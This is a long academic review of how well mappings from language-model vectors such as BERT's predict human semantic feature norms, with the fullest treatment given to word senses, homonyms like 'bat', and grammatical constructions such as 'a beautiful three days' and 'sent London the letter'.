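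For most of the 14 dimensions, the activity of the best component correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. This included sensory dimensions on which the models' own ratings were far below the human ceiling. Correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. All these correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the best of many components and to evaluate it. Testing a regression on held-out words avoids this bias, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

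Chlapanis and colleagues also fixed the best component for a dimension at a high value in the smaller model. The model then listed more properties of the matching kind, with increases of 5.3 percent for the senses and 14.7 percent for social content. The components therefore influence what the model produces, but many of them, like the directions found by regression, were also active for words outside their dimension.

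Newer studies differ on whether sensory features are the hardest to predict. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. They used the ratings to explain similarities between the brain activity of a storyteller and that of 22 listeners. Models and people diverged most on emotion, social content and whether something is alive. Xu and colleagues compared model and human ratings directly and found emotion and other non-sensory dimensions the easiest to predict. A model's ratings can follow human ratings fairly well and still differ in the part that helps explain brain activity.

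### Four explanations of a miss

When a mapping fails to predict a feature that people listed, or predicts one that they didn't, there are four main explanations:

1. *People left the feature unsaid.* The prediction is then correct and the norms are incomplete. Researchers can test this by asking people directly whether the feature applies.
2. *Text rarely states the feature.* Predictions should then be better for features that the training text mentions more often, and a model trained on images may succeed where text models fail.
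3. *The vector lacks the feature.* The text contains the information, but the vector does not preserve it. A different layer, or another model trained on the same text, should then do better with the same mapping and words.
4. *The mapping had too few examples.* The score should then keep rising as researchers add words that have the feature, without any change to the vectors.

Lucy and Gauthier found that the scores of individual features correlated at 0.83 between word2vec and GloVe, although the two methods had learned from different texts. Either the norms were noisy and incomplete for the features that both methods predicted badly, or both methods missed information because they relied on text. The datasets were too small to show which explanation was right. Oneata and colleagues later found that text and image models mostly have trouble with the same features, which makes a lack of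 information in text less likely as the main cause.

*Is dangerous* scored 51.0 with Gemma, well below the 71.8 for *tastes sweet*. In the McRae norms, 121 of 541 words (22 percent) have the feature *is dangerous*. After GPT-4o judged every pair, 299 of 1,854 objects (16 percent) had it. For *tastes good*, the share rose from 5 to 18 percent. Although the two lists contain different objects, this suggests that participants usually mention danger but often leave out good taste. The completed labels should also have filled most of the remaining gaps.

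Text doesn't seem to lack information about danger either. Gemma's vectors predicted it better than vectors from photographs did, by 12 points over Swin-V2 and 6 over CLIP's image vectors. Gemma also did 12 points better than CLIP's word vectors, with the same objects, labels and kind of classifier. So part of CLIP's trouble must come from its vectors or the captions it learned from. Researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same text to separate these two causes.

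A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main problem, since each classifier was trained on about 240 dangerous objects. The correction for chance partly explains the low score. A classifier that labeled a random 16 percent of objects as dangerous would have an F1 of 16, so even perfect predictions would score only 84 after the correction.

The rest may arise because people disagree about what counts as dangerous, which none of the four explanations covers. Oneata and colleagues mention a corkscrew as a doubtful case. Fourteen of McRae's 30 participants called a knife dangerous, but Sommerauer and Fokkens list kitchen knives as not dangerous in the title of their paper on this feature. If several people judged every object, researchers could score the predictions only on objects on which the judges agree. A much higher score on these objects would show that the disagreement is to blame.

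### Rare features and unequal comparisons

Comparisons between kinds of feature are open to the objection that, in sparse norms, some kinds apply to many more words than others. A category such as *is an animal* gives a classifier dozens of examples, while a specific fact about one animal may give it only a few, so categories could score better simply because they are common. In dense norms every word has a rating, and as Chronis and colleagues point out, a low rating there doesn't mean that the feature is irrelevant. But the ratings of some features, such as taste, vary much less than those of others.

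Lucy and Gauthier partly controlled for this problem by requiring at least five words for each feature, as did Oneata and colleagues. This removes features that no classifier could learn, but a feature with five words is still much harder to learn than one with a hundred. Only 267 of the 2,526 McRae features met Lucy and Gauthier's minimum, so comparisons of this type leave out the other nine tenths. Lucy and Gauthier also chose the strength of the penalty on large weights separately for each feature, which reduces overfitting but can't replace missing examples.

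Oneata and colleagues go further by using their completed norms and correcting for chance. The correction removes the advantage common features have from being easy to guess, but these features still provide more examples to learn from. Utsumi avoids the problem of rare features by using the Binder ratings, though the ratings still vary more for some features than for others. Gupta and colleagues compare each kind of perception with a baseline that always predicts the average, but they rank the kinds by raw error.

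Xu and colleagues control best for uneven ratings because they compare models with people separately on each dimension. If most words are rated as having almost no taste, people will also disagree about their order, which lowers the human benchmark. The finding that models do worse on sensory dimensions is therefore stronger evidence than a difference in raw scores. But it concerns the ratings chatbots give when asked, and Wu and colleagues show that these can be poor even when the model has the information.

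A fair test of feature prediction from vectors would use the same number of examples for every kind of feature. Researchers could pick categories, uses and visual features that each apply to at least 40 objects in completed norms. They could then train each classifier on 20 objects with the feature and 20 without it, and test it on an equally balanced set. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 40 training examples would show whether visual features just need more examples or are still predicted less accurately however many the classifier gets.

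## Predicting features for a word in one sentence

BERT computes one vector for *fire* in a sentence about a campfire and another in a sentence about machine guns, so a mapping could predict different features for the two. Training it on such cases would require norms for many words in many sentences, and nobody has collected norms on that scale. Chronis and colleagues therefore train the mapping on type vectors and then apply it to token vectors. Ranganathan and colleagues do the same in their software.

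### From a word's average to a single use

A token vector has as many entries as a type vector, so the mapping will turn it into a row of features whether or not the result makes sense. Suppose the mapping is linear, f(x) = b + Wx, and x̄ is the average of a word's token vectors. The prediction for one of those tokens, xᵢ, is then

f(xᵢ) = f(x̄) + W(xᵢ − x̄)

The first term is the prediction for the word in general, which training compares with the norms. The second term adjusts that prediction for this particular sentence. The adjustments add up to zero across the averaged sentences, so training never compares them with anything.

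The adjustments can still be right. The mapping learns W from differences between words, such as *sparrow* and *bulldozer*, and two uses of one word may differ in the same direction as two such words do. If so, the predicted value of *has feathers* should be higher for a *crane* in a marsh than for a *crane* on a building site, and the value of *made of metal* should be lower. Chronis and Erk found that the psychiatric uses of *asylum* lie close to *madhouse*, which gives some reason to expect this.

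Applying a mapping trained on averaged vectors to a single token's vector can also fail in several ways. A token vector reflects more than the word's meaning, including its grammatical role and the words around it. Averaging over 200 unrelated sentences shrinks this variation by a factor of about 14 (the square root of 200), so training does little to make the mapping ignore it. A weight that was harmless in training can then badly distort the prediction for a single token. The vector may also contain so much information about the neighbouring words that the mapping predicts their features instead.

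Another problem comes from the norms. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) compared ratings of ambiguous words in sentences with ratings of the same words alone. The ratings of words alone were closer to those for the word's dominant sense, the one that comes to mind most easily. A type vector, however, averages over all the senses in the sampled sentences. For an ambiguous word, the mapping therefore learns to connect a mixture of senses with features that belong mostly to one sense.

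### Training with several vectors per word

Chronis and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by training on five cluster centres per word instead of one average. They borrowed the idea from multi-instance learning, where each label applies to a whole bag of examples. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive, but the label doesn't identify which. Similarly, nobody has marked which of a word's five centres its norms describe.

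PLSR treats the centres as five examples with the same label. For the neural network, the researchers added an attention mechanism that learns a weight for each of the five centres and passes on their weighted average, so the network can learn to rely on the centres that fit the norms. When the network predicts features for a word in a sentence, the input is a single token, and the mechanism has no other inputs to weight it against.

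Chronis and colleagues conclude that training on several vectors mostly makes little difference. This is unsurprising for PLSR because it chooses its first shared dimension by covariance, and five examples with the same label have the same covariance with the features as five copies of their average. Identical labels also train the regression to predict the same features for every use of a word, when it needs to learn how features differ between uses. Training on several vectors did improve PLSR's predictions for whole words on the Buchanan norms, but this gain disappeared when the researchers tested single uses.

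### Separating the senses of a word

Chronis and colleagues had no norms for words in context, so they first tested the predictions indirectly. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. The annotations distinguish, for example, the *right* in "Water is a human right" from the *right* that is the opposite of left. If the mapping works, two uses of a noun should have similar predicted features when their senses are close, and different ones when their senses are far apart.

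They measured the closeness of two senses s and t by Wu-Palmer similarity:

sim(s, t) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(s) + depth(t))

Here c is the most specific WordNet category that includes both senses, and depth is the distance from the top of the hierarchy. Two uses with the same sense get a 1. The researchers took up to 30 occurrences of each sense, which gave 1,045,966 pairs of occurrences from 8,021 nouns. They then correlated the Wu-Palmer similarity of each pair with the cosine between the two rows of predicted features:

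| Mapping | Vectors per word in training | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLSR | one | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| PLSR | five | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Neural network | one | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Neural network | five | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Label propagation | one or five | about 0 | 0.10 | about 0 |

A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 percent of the variance. The million pairs also provide less evidence than they seem to. A noun with 30 occurrences in each of two senses contributes 1,770 pairs, and a noun with two occurrences contributes one, so common nouns with several senses dominate the result. Much of the correlation could also come from the difference between pairs with the same sense and pairs with different senses, so it doesn't show whether the predictions also distinguish close senses from distant ones, which was the reason for using WordNet.

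The researchers ran the same test on BERT's layer 8 vectors, without any mapping, and got 0.41. They conclude that PLSR's predictions for McRae and Buchanan are as sensitive to context as the original vectors, and that its predictions for Binder are less sensitive. PLSR was trained only on differences between words, so it could have discarded the differences between senses, but these results show that it did not.

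The correlation with WordNet doesn't show that the predicted features are correct. A mapping can recover similarities without recovering features, as Herasimchyk and colleagues argue for whole words. With 2,526 outputs, as many as McRae has features, a mapping with random weights would typically change the cosine between two vectors by less than 0.02. The correlation would therefore stay near 0.41, even though the predicted features would be meaningless.

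The tie with BERT is slightly disappointing. Cosine similarities between BERT's vectors also reflect grammar and neighbouring words, which have little to do with WordNet senses, so a mapping that kept only the meaning should have done better than the raw vectors.

Turton and colleagues ran a similar test with the Word-in-Context dataset, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They predicted the Binder features of both uses from BERT-large and trained a logistic regression to make the decision from the cosine between the two predictions alone. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for cosines from the best layer of BERT-large.

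Here the Binder features lost almost no performance, while in the SemCor test their score fell from 0.41 to 0.30. A yes-or-no question is easier than a graded comparison, which may explain part of the difference. Turton and colleagues also predicted each feature from the layer that worked best for it, and trained on sentences they had chosen to match the rated sense.

Predicted features let researchers inspect the mistakes. In one pair of sentences, annotators had given *caught* the same sense, but the mapping predicted higher values of *Biomotion* and *Body* for the second. Turton and colleagues point out that these values suit someone physically catching something better than something catching fire.

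### Bats, hoses and other homonyms

The McRae norms allow a more direct test because they list ten ambiguous words twice, once for each meaning. There is one row for the *bat* that flies and another for the *bat* used in baseball, and likewise for *board*, *bow*, *cap*, *crane*, *hose*, *mink*, *mouse*, *pipe* and *tank*. The Buchanan norms include these words too. Chronis and colleagues removed all 20 entries, retrained the mappings, and predicted features for the words in 1,093 sentences from a large collection of American English. The scores are MAP@k, measured against the features of the meaning used in the sentence:

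| Mapping | McRae, one vector per word | McRae, five | Buchanan, one | Buchanan, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLSR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Label propagation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The paper's text gives 0.42 as the best score on Buchanan, but its table lists 0.58 for label propagation. The table is probably right, because an appendix also describes label propagation as particularly good at this test when it has several vectors per word.

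The score of 0.50 on McRae is well above the 0.34 that PLSR reached for ordinary held-out words. Features are unlikely to be easier to predict for one use of an ambiguous word than for a whole word, so the choice of test items probably explains much of the gap. The test covers only 20 meanings, with uneven numbers of sentences. The researchers say they stopped at 50 sentences per meaning, but their list has 14 for the *crane* that flies and 207 for the *cap* that people wear, which is 19 percent of all the sentences. If the score is an average over sentences, good predictions for this meaning of *cap* would raise it considerably.

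The scores also don't show how well the mapping distinguishes the two meanings. The researchers could have measured this by also scoring each prediction against the features of the wrong meaning. A mapping that scores 0.50 for the right meaning of *bat* and 0.10 for the wrong one clearly uses the sentence, while one that scores 0.50 and 0.40 hardly uses it.

Label propagation does very badly on SemCor but has the best score on the Buchanan homonyms. This is because it gives a new vector the features of the nearest point in its graph. BERT's vectors for different uses of a word tend to be close together, so two senses often have the same nearest point and get identical predictions, with a cosine of 1.

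In the homonym test with five vectors per word, the graph already contained five points for *bat*, without features. Some could represent flying bats and receive features from other animals, while others could represent baseball bats and receive features from sports equipment. The method then only had to match a new sentence to the right point. Label propagation can separate meanings if the graph already contains similar uses of the same word, even without their features. This explains the rise from 0.25 to 0.58 on Buchanan, but not why the same change had no effect on McRae.

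### Five uses of *fire*

Chronis and colleagues examined the predictions for five clusters of BERT vectors for *fire*. This tests averages over similar uses of the word, not single tokens. They labelled the clusters as figurative, destructive ("There was a fire at Mr's store and they called it arson"), artillery, cooking, and compounds such as *fire brigade* and *fire hydrant*.

The strongest predictions were much the same for all five clusters. *Hot* was among the top ten Buchanan features for every cluster except artillery. To find the features that set each cluster apart, the researchers took each feature's predicted value for that cluster, subtracted its average over the other four, and listed the five largest differences. For a linear mapping, the subtraction removes everything the uses have in common and leaves only the adjustments for context, which were never checked during training.

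| Use of *fire* | Buchanan | McRae | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | animal, color, light, fire, burn | has legs, is hard, different sizes, has 4 legs, is large | Color, Needs, Harm, Cognition, Temperature |
| Destructive | destroy, build, cause, break, person | different colors, a mammal, made of paper, made of cement, explodes | Unpleasant, Fearful, Sad, Consequential, Harm |
| Artillery | act, weapon, kill, loud, human | a weapon, used for killing, made of metal, is loud, used for war | UpperLimb, Communication, Social, Audition, Head |
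| Cooking | hot, food, wood, burn, heat | found in kitchens, used for cooking, requires gas, an appliance, is hot | Pleasant, Needs, Happy, Near, Temperature |
| Compounds | person, place, work, office, law | has doors, used for transportation, a bird, has feathers, eats | Biomotion, Face, Speech, Body, Unpleasant |

Many of these predictions are sensible. Destructive fires are frightening and have consequences, and cooking fires are pleasant and near. The McRae mapping does well on artillery and cooking but produces nonsense for the other three uses, such as legs for figurative fire and feathers for fire brigades. Chronis and colleagues attribute this to the McRae norms, which contain words close in meaning to the two concrete uses, such as *gun* and *oven*, but no abstract words.

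The same explanation casts some doubt on the good predictions. The mapping seems to return the features of the nearest thing in the norms, including the ones that don't apply. A gun is made of metal, but a burst of gunfire isn't. An oven is an appliance and may require gas, but a campfire isn't an appliance and doesn't require gas. In the compounds, the features *person*, *work* and *office* suit a fire brigade better than a fire, so the mapping probably predicts features of the neighbouring word or the whole phrase.

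Such lists are also easy to overinterpret. With 3,981 Buchanan features, some will always rank highest, and a reader who knows which cluster they came from can often find a connection. The lists would be more convincing if people who saw only the features could match them to the uses.

Abstract uses of words other than *fire* also cause problems. For *haunt* in a sentence about a place where demons are said to gather, the Buchanan mapping predicted *dead*, *bad*, *place* and *person*, while the McRae mapping predicted *is expensive*, *is smelly* and *made of wood*. In the SemCor test, all the mappings separated the senses of concrete words better than those of abstract words, and the difference was largest for McRae and smallest for Binder. BERT's own vectors showed the same pattern, so the norms can't be the only cause. Perhaps WordNet's distances between abstract senses correspond less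 well to differences in how people use the words.

### What people say about words in context

Frassinelli and Lenci (2012), in *Concepts in context*, collected a small set of feature norms for words in context. They asked 125 people to list properties of eight things, including an apple and a knife. Participants saw the word alone, in one of two sentences, or with one of two pictures. One sentence had an apple ripening on a tree, and the other had a man buying one at a market. Chronis and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no feature norms existed for words in context, which is true only of large collections.

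About 80 percent of the properties that name a category or describe the thing itself came up in both contexts. The share was 65 percent for properties of the situation, such as where the thing is found, and 46 percent for evaluations and other thoughts about it. These figures probably overstate the effect of context, because 85 percent of the properties that came up in just one context were each mentioned by only one person. A mapping that predicts nearly the same features in every sentence may therefore be right for a concrete noun used in one sense.

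Changes of sense have a larger effect. Trott and Bergen had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, using the eleven 0-to-5 scales of the Lancaster norms. At least ten people rated each sentence on each scale. "Market" got much higher ratings for vision in "fish market" and "flea market" than in "housing market" and "stock market". The largest difference between two uses on any scale averaged 1.79 points for unrelated meanings, 1.37 for related meanings and about 0.93 for the same sense. Some of that 0.93 must be noise, since it averages the largest of eleven differences, each based on few ratings.

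They also compared these ratings with vectors from 12 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The distance between two uses in a model's vectors helped predict how related people found them, but adding the distance between the human ratings always improved the prediction. This could mean that the vectors lack some of what people know about each use, or only that the cosine gives too little weight to the relevant directions, which a trained mapping could correct.

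Turton and colleagues found that training helps a lot. They used ratings that van Dantzig and colleagues had published in 2011 for 774 pairs such as *abrasive lava* and *abrasive sandpaper*. People rated how strongly they experience the property through each of five senses, and *abrasive* got 2.37 for touch with lava and 4.81 with sandpaper. From BERT-large's vector for the property word in each pair, a neural network predicted the ratings with an average R² of 0.729. With the average of the word's vectors from its two pairs, the score was 0.607, and with static vectors it was 0.47. (The paper gives 0.523 for the static vectors, but its scores for the five senses average 0.47.)

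So BERT's token vectors contain information about how context changes these ratings. But this network learned from ratings in context, which a mapping trained on type vectors doesn't have. The paper also doesn't mention keeping both pairs that contain the same property word in the same part of the data. If they were separated, the network's training data already included most test words, paired with another noun.

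Data now exist to test the step from type to token vectors directly. In addition to Trott and Bergen's ratings, *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) provides ratings from 921 people on Binder's scales, for words alone and in sentences written to strengthen or weaken one feature. A researcher could train a mapping on the Lancaster ratings of words alone and apply it to Trott and Bergen's 448 sentences. The score should measure only how well the mapping predicts differences between uses of the same word. Otherwise, a mapping that ignored the sentence could do well by predicting that a chicken is easier to see than a legal case.

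## What predicted features show about grammatical constructions

"Three beautiful days" and "a beautiful three days" can describe the same holiday, but linguists argue that the second phrase presents the days as a single stretch of time. They call a grammatical pattern like this a *construction*, and the way it presents what it describes a *construal*. Chronis and colleagues developed their mappings mainly to detect construals, but first tested them on word senses to check that they worked for individual uses of a word.

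The researcher predicts features for the same noun in two sentences that have nearly the same words but different constructions, then subtracts one set of values from the other. As with the uses of *fire*, the subtraction removes what the mapping predicts for the word in general, including any mistakes, so it can reveal small effects that neither list of features would show by itself. But it doesn't remove other effects of the rearrangement on the vector, such as those of a different neighbouring word.

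### A beautiful three days

Some evidence for this construal comes from contexts where the phrase sounds wrong. If an essay's eloquent paragraphs are separated by pages of gibberish, it can be said to contain "a few eloquent paragraphs", but "an eloquent few paragraphs" sounds odd, apparently because it presents the paragraphs as one continuous unit. The construction sounds most natural with units of measurement such as days and feet, though "a lucky three students" is possible.

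Chronis and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a collection that Kyle Mahowald had generated from templates, and compared each noun with the same noun in the ordinary word order. They predicted the Buchanan features with PLSR and ranked them by how much they changed:

| Higher in | Features |
|---|---|
| "a beautiful three days" | measure, one, green, unit, grow |
| "three beautiful days" | animal, leg, child, human, please |

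In "They consumed an ugly five meals", the predicted values for the noun *meals* were 0.18 for *measure* and 0.13 for *unit*. In "They consumed five ugly meals", they were 0.05 and 0.04. A meal isn't a unit of measurement, so the higher values must come from the rest of the sentence. But the researchers chose this pair because the difference was particularly large, and they don't give the average change over all the sentences.

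*Measure*, *one* and *unit* fit the theory, and they are unlikely to have reached the top five by chance. Suppose 40 of the 3,981 Buchanan features would have counted as a fit. Five features drawn at random would include three that fit about once in 100,000 draws. A chance result is more likely than that, because *measure* and *unit* probably apply to many of the same words, and PLSR's shared dimensions then make their predicted values rise together. If the three features count as a single hit, the chance is about one in a hundred for a given place on the list.

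*Green* and *grow* don't fit the theory, and Chronis and colleagues don't discuss them. Both are typical features of plants, so the change of construction may also have moved the nouns slightly towards plants, for no obvious reason. A researcher who thought the construction suggests growth could have cited these two features and ignored *measure*. Measuring how much *green* rises when only the adjective changes, say from "beautiful" to "lovely", would show how large a change has to be before it needs an explanation.

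The three features that fit may also have a simpler cause. In the construction, the numeral comes directly before the noun ("five meals"), whereas in the ordinary version the adjective does ("ugly meals"). BERT's vector for a noun contains information about neighbouring words, and the feature *one* could come from the article *a*. A matched control would change the word order without adding *a*, as in "their beautiful three days" and "their three beautiful days". If *measure* rose just as much there, the increase would not depend on the singular article, which makes the construction so unusual.

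### The same noun as subject and as object

English subjects tend to be people or animals that do something, and objects tend to be things that are acted on. A noun's position alone also affects how people understand it. In Kako's *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subject as more agent-like than the object, even in nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg".

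To test whether BERT's vectors show a similar effect, Chronis and colleagues used sentences from *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022). Papadimitriou and colleagues had searched a grammatically annotated collection of English for verbs whose subject and object were both nouns, then swapped the two nouns. For example, "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner".

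Papadimitriou and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects by their vectors. The classifiers identified the roles with high accuracy from vectors in BERT's higher layers, both in ordinary sentences and in versions with the subject and object swapped. When the researchers shuffled the sentences so that no word moved more than two places, accuracy for nouns in unusual roles fell to about chance. BERT's vectors therefore reflect grammatical role and not just whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence.

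Chronis and colleagues used a neural network to predict the Binder features of the subject and object in 486 natural sentences and in versions with the two nouns swapped. In the natural sentences, subjects had higher values than objects for *Biomotion*, *Body* and *Human*. This could reflect which words people use as subjects, since the highest values for *Biomotion* belonged to *animals*, *reptiles*, *cat* and *dog*. But *Biomotion* also rose when the same noun moved from object to subject, and the features typical of subjects fell towards neutral when a noun moved from subject to object. Several of these changes remained significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

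They then trained a classifier to identify subjects from the predicted features alone. It was right for 80 percent of the nouns in natural sentences and 73 percent in swapped ones. A rule based only on the word would give *chambermaid* the same label in both versions and be wrong in one of them, so its two accuracies would add up to 100 percent. The classifier's add up to 153 percent, so the predicted features must depend on the sentence as well as the word.

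This argument depends on the same classifier having handled both versions. The paper's wording suggests that it did but isn't conclusive. A classifier fitted only to swapped sentences could have learned that their subjects are usually things.

Another classifier used the predicted features of one noun to decide whether a sentence was natural or had its subject and object swapped. It was right 70 percent of the time for subjects and 71 percent for objects. A noun's position therefore changes its predicted features, but they still depend on the word itself. For example, the features predicted for "chambermaid" in object position are probably still more animate than those of a typical object.

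### Sending London a letter

In "I sent London the letter", *London* sounds like a person, or perhaps an office. In "I sent the letter to London", it is most naturally a city. Linguists' explanation is that the first construction normally describes a change of possession, so the recipient must be able to own something, while the second can also describe movement to a place.

Ranganathan and colleagues tested this with seven Binder features, which they chose by their definitions. These are their predictions for *London*, from BERT's layer 8:

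| Feature | Definition | "sent London the letter" | "sent the letter to London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomotion | moves like a living thing | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Body | has human-like body parts | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Human | has human-like intentions, plans or goals | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Face | has a human-like face | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Speech | talks | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Landmark | has a fixed location, as on a map | 1.83 | 3.43 |
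| Scene | brings a particular setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

All seven features change in the expected direction. On average, the five features for people rise from 0.30 to 0.89, and the two for places fall from 3.93 to 2.21. Even so, *London* remains more of a place than a person in both sentences. A value of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 6 is close to "not at all", so the first construction weakens the reading of *London* as a city more than it strengthens the reading of it as a person.

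For a larger test, they asked ChatGPT for names that can belong to people or places, such as *Jordan* and *Dakota*, then checked the names by hand and kept 15. They combined these with six verbs and five senders to make 450 pairs of sentences. They ran the pairs through BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and predicted the features from every layer. The features changed in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 36 combinations of model and layer, and the changes were largest in layers 6 to 9.

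Three models agree, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of BERT's training. But the 450 pairs contain only 15 different names, and neighbouring layers of a model have similar vectors, so the number of pairs and the number of layers don't measure how much independent evidence there is.

The software behind this study, *semantic-features*, is free to use. It uses a language model and a collection of texts to build a type vector for each word in the norms. It then trains a neural network on 80 percent of the words and uses the other 20 percent to choose settings such as the number of hidden units. Users have to obtain the texts and the norms themselves.

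An online demo needs no programming. The user types a sentence, marks a word, and chooses a model, a layer and one of the three norms. The demo lists the predicted features from highest to lowest. Ranganathan and colleagues trained 117 networks for it, which matches one network for each combination of three models, 13 layers and three norms. To study a construction, a user has to run both versions of a sentence and compare the values.

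The study of "a beautiful three days" used PLSR, but the tool offers only neural networks, so repeating the study exactly would require other software.

### Who acts and who is affected

The studies so far train the mapping on whole words and then apply it to single uses, where it may not work. Research on semantic roles can avoid this step because people have rated the participants of events in particular sentences. The linguist David Dowty argued that agents and patients are bundles of properties rather than sharply separate categories. Typical agents act by choice, are aware of what they do and cause changes, while typical patients undergo changes. In 2016, White and colleagues turned such properties into 14 questions, such as how likely it is that someone chose to be involved in an event.

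Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2022), in *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, trained PLSR to predict these ratings from BERT-large's vector for the verb. In a first experiment with one vector per verb, a verb's predicted and real profiles correlated at 0.74 on average. Random vectors reached 0.64 because most verbs have similar profiles. The correlations for single properties across verbs were more informative, averaging 0.39, compared with −0.07 for random vectors and 0.31 for the best static vectors in Lebani and Lenci's earlier *Investigating Dowty's Proto-Roles with Embeddings* (2021).

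With a separate vector for every use of a verb, the average correlation for single properties was 0.43 for subjects and 0.38 for objects. This is direct evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about roles in particular sentences, because the researchers trained the mapping on ratings of some sentences and tested it on others.

They then applied the mapping to verbs such as *break*, which can appear in "Tony broke the window" and "The window broke". In 35 of 50 pairs, the subject of the first kind of sentence got higher values for agent properties, as expected. However, the subject is a different noun in each sentence, so the higher values may come from Tony being a person and not from the construction. In 6 of the 15 failures, the subject of the second kind of sentence was the more animate one, which supports this suspicion. Pairs such as "The children rolled the ball" and "The children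 rolled down the hill" would keep the subject the same.

The same team compared four models in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models* (Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, 2024). The scores are average correlations for single properties:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | encoder | 336 million | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | encoder | about 60 million | 0.44 | 0.38 |
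| GPT2-XL | decoder | 1.5 billion | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Pythia | decoder | 70 million | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Model size makes little difference here, and decoders do much worse only for objects. In English the object usually follows the verb, so a decoder's vector for the verb can't contain information about it. The low scores therefore don't show that decoders represent patients badly.

### How grammar can pass for meaning

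The apparent change in a noun's meaning could come from the noun's own vector or from the mapping. Chen and Yavaş (2026), in *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, studied a similar effect, which linguists call *coercion*, without any mapping. In "I finished the pizza", the verb requires an activity but the noun names a food, so readers supply an activity such as eating. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general rule that when a word clashes with the structure around it, the word's meaning changes to fit the structure.

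Chen and Yavaş sorted nouns into ten types and, for each use of a noun, found the ten most similar uses of other nouns. In ordinary sentences, 63 percent of these neighbours were of the same type as the noun. In the 81 sentences with coercion, 50 percent were, and 17 percent were of the type the context called for. The other eight types averaged about 4 percent each. So BERT's vectors move towards the meaning the context requires, but they mostly still reflect the noun's own type. This resembles the predictions for *London*, which suggests that the mapping isn't the only cause of those predictions.

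The mapping can still exaggerate such effects because it is trained on vectors averaged over many occurrences of each noun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that animate nouns are subjects in 60 percent of their occurrences and other nouns in 30 percent. Their averaged vectors then differ slightly in the direction that marks a subject, and the mapping can use this direction to predict *Biomotion*. If it attributes 0.2 rating points to this gap of 30 percentage points, then moving a single noun from object to subject, a change of 100 percentage points, raises its predicted *Biomotion* by about 0.67 rating points. That is as large as the average change in the features for people in the *London* example.

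The other two studies have the same problem. Measurement words often follow a numeral and place names often follow a preposition, so the mapping may have learned that nouns in these positions have high values for *measure* or *Landmark*.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Chronis and colleagues treat BERT as a compressed record of how people use language. The link between position and animacy is part of the finding if they mean only that a noun in subject position is used like animate nouns, but it is a confound if they mean that BERT represents that particular head as able to move by itself. Researchers could remove the confound by building every type vector from sentences in which the word is an object. The mapping then couldn't learn to associate position with animacy, so any remaining increase for subjects would be much better evidence for the second claim.

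In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to study how word meanings change over time. They trained mappings from BERT's last layer to the Binder features and applied them to texts from different periods. Between the 1910s and the 2000s, the predicted values of *plane* rose for *Motion* and *Path*, and those of *terrific* rose for *Pleasant* and fell for *Harm*.

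They also tested how well distances between individual uses of a word matched human scores for how much 37 words had changed. The correlation was 0.645 for BERT's own vectors, using cosine distance. Depending on the period of the training texts, it was 0.644 or 0.667 for a linear mapping and 0.587 or 0.442 for a neural network. With so few words, the linear mapping's slight lead over BERT means little, but the neural network seems to have lost or distorted some differences between uses. Both studies that predicted Binder features for constructions used neural networks, so they are worth repeating with a linear mapping.

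Experiments that alter a model's internal representations provide some evidence that it uses animacy when it processes a sentence, which the findings above do not show. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) examined sentences in which a phrase such as "which book" stands far from the verb it belongs to. It transferred this grammatical property from one construction to another, and the transfer worked better when both constructions involved animate nouns or both involved inanimate ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who identified parts of GPT-2 small through which animacy influences the choice between active and passive sentences.

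### Reading *animal* as animacy

Chronis and colleagues conclude from the predicted features *animal*, *child* and *human* that nouns are more animate in "three beautiful days" than in "a beautiful three days". They admit that this is an inference, and that their method can't fully separate the model's contribution from the mapping's. The single-word features of the Buchanan norms make the inference harder. People might list *animal* for a dog because it is an animal, or for a leash because it is used on animals. *Leg* could refer to an animal's leg or a table's, and *please* has no clear connection to animacy.

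The Binder features are easier to interpret because participants answered a written question about each one. Ranganathan and colleagues also chose their features based on the definitions, so they couldn't pick whichever changed most. But the mapping may not have captured the property that a feature's label names. *Biomotion*, *Body*, *Face* and *Speech* all have high ratings for people, so an increase in all four may reflect a single change.

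One alternative is to train a separate classifier for animacy and check which features it relies on most. Chronis and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to label the training examples and decide, for instance, whether a clock that "sings" the hour is animate. Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, instead use human ratings to find a direction in the vector space for one property at a time, such as how much a verb's subject acts as an agent. This measures the property directly, but a researcher has to know in advance which property to look for. Predicted feature norms can suggest properties that nobody thought of, but they also produce unhelpful ones such as *green*.

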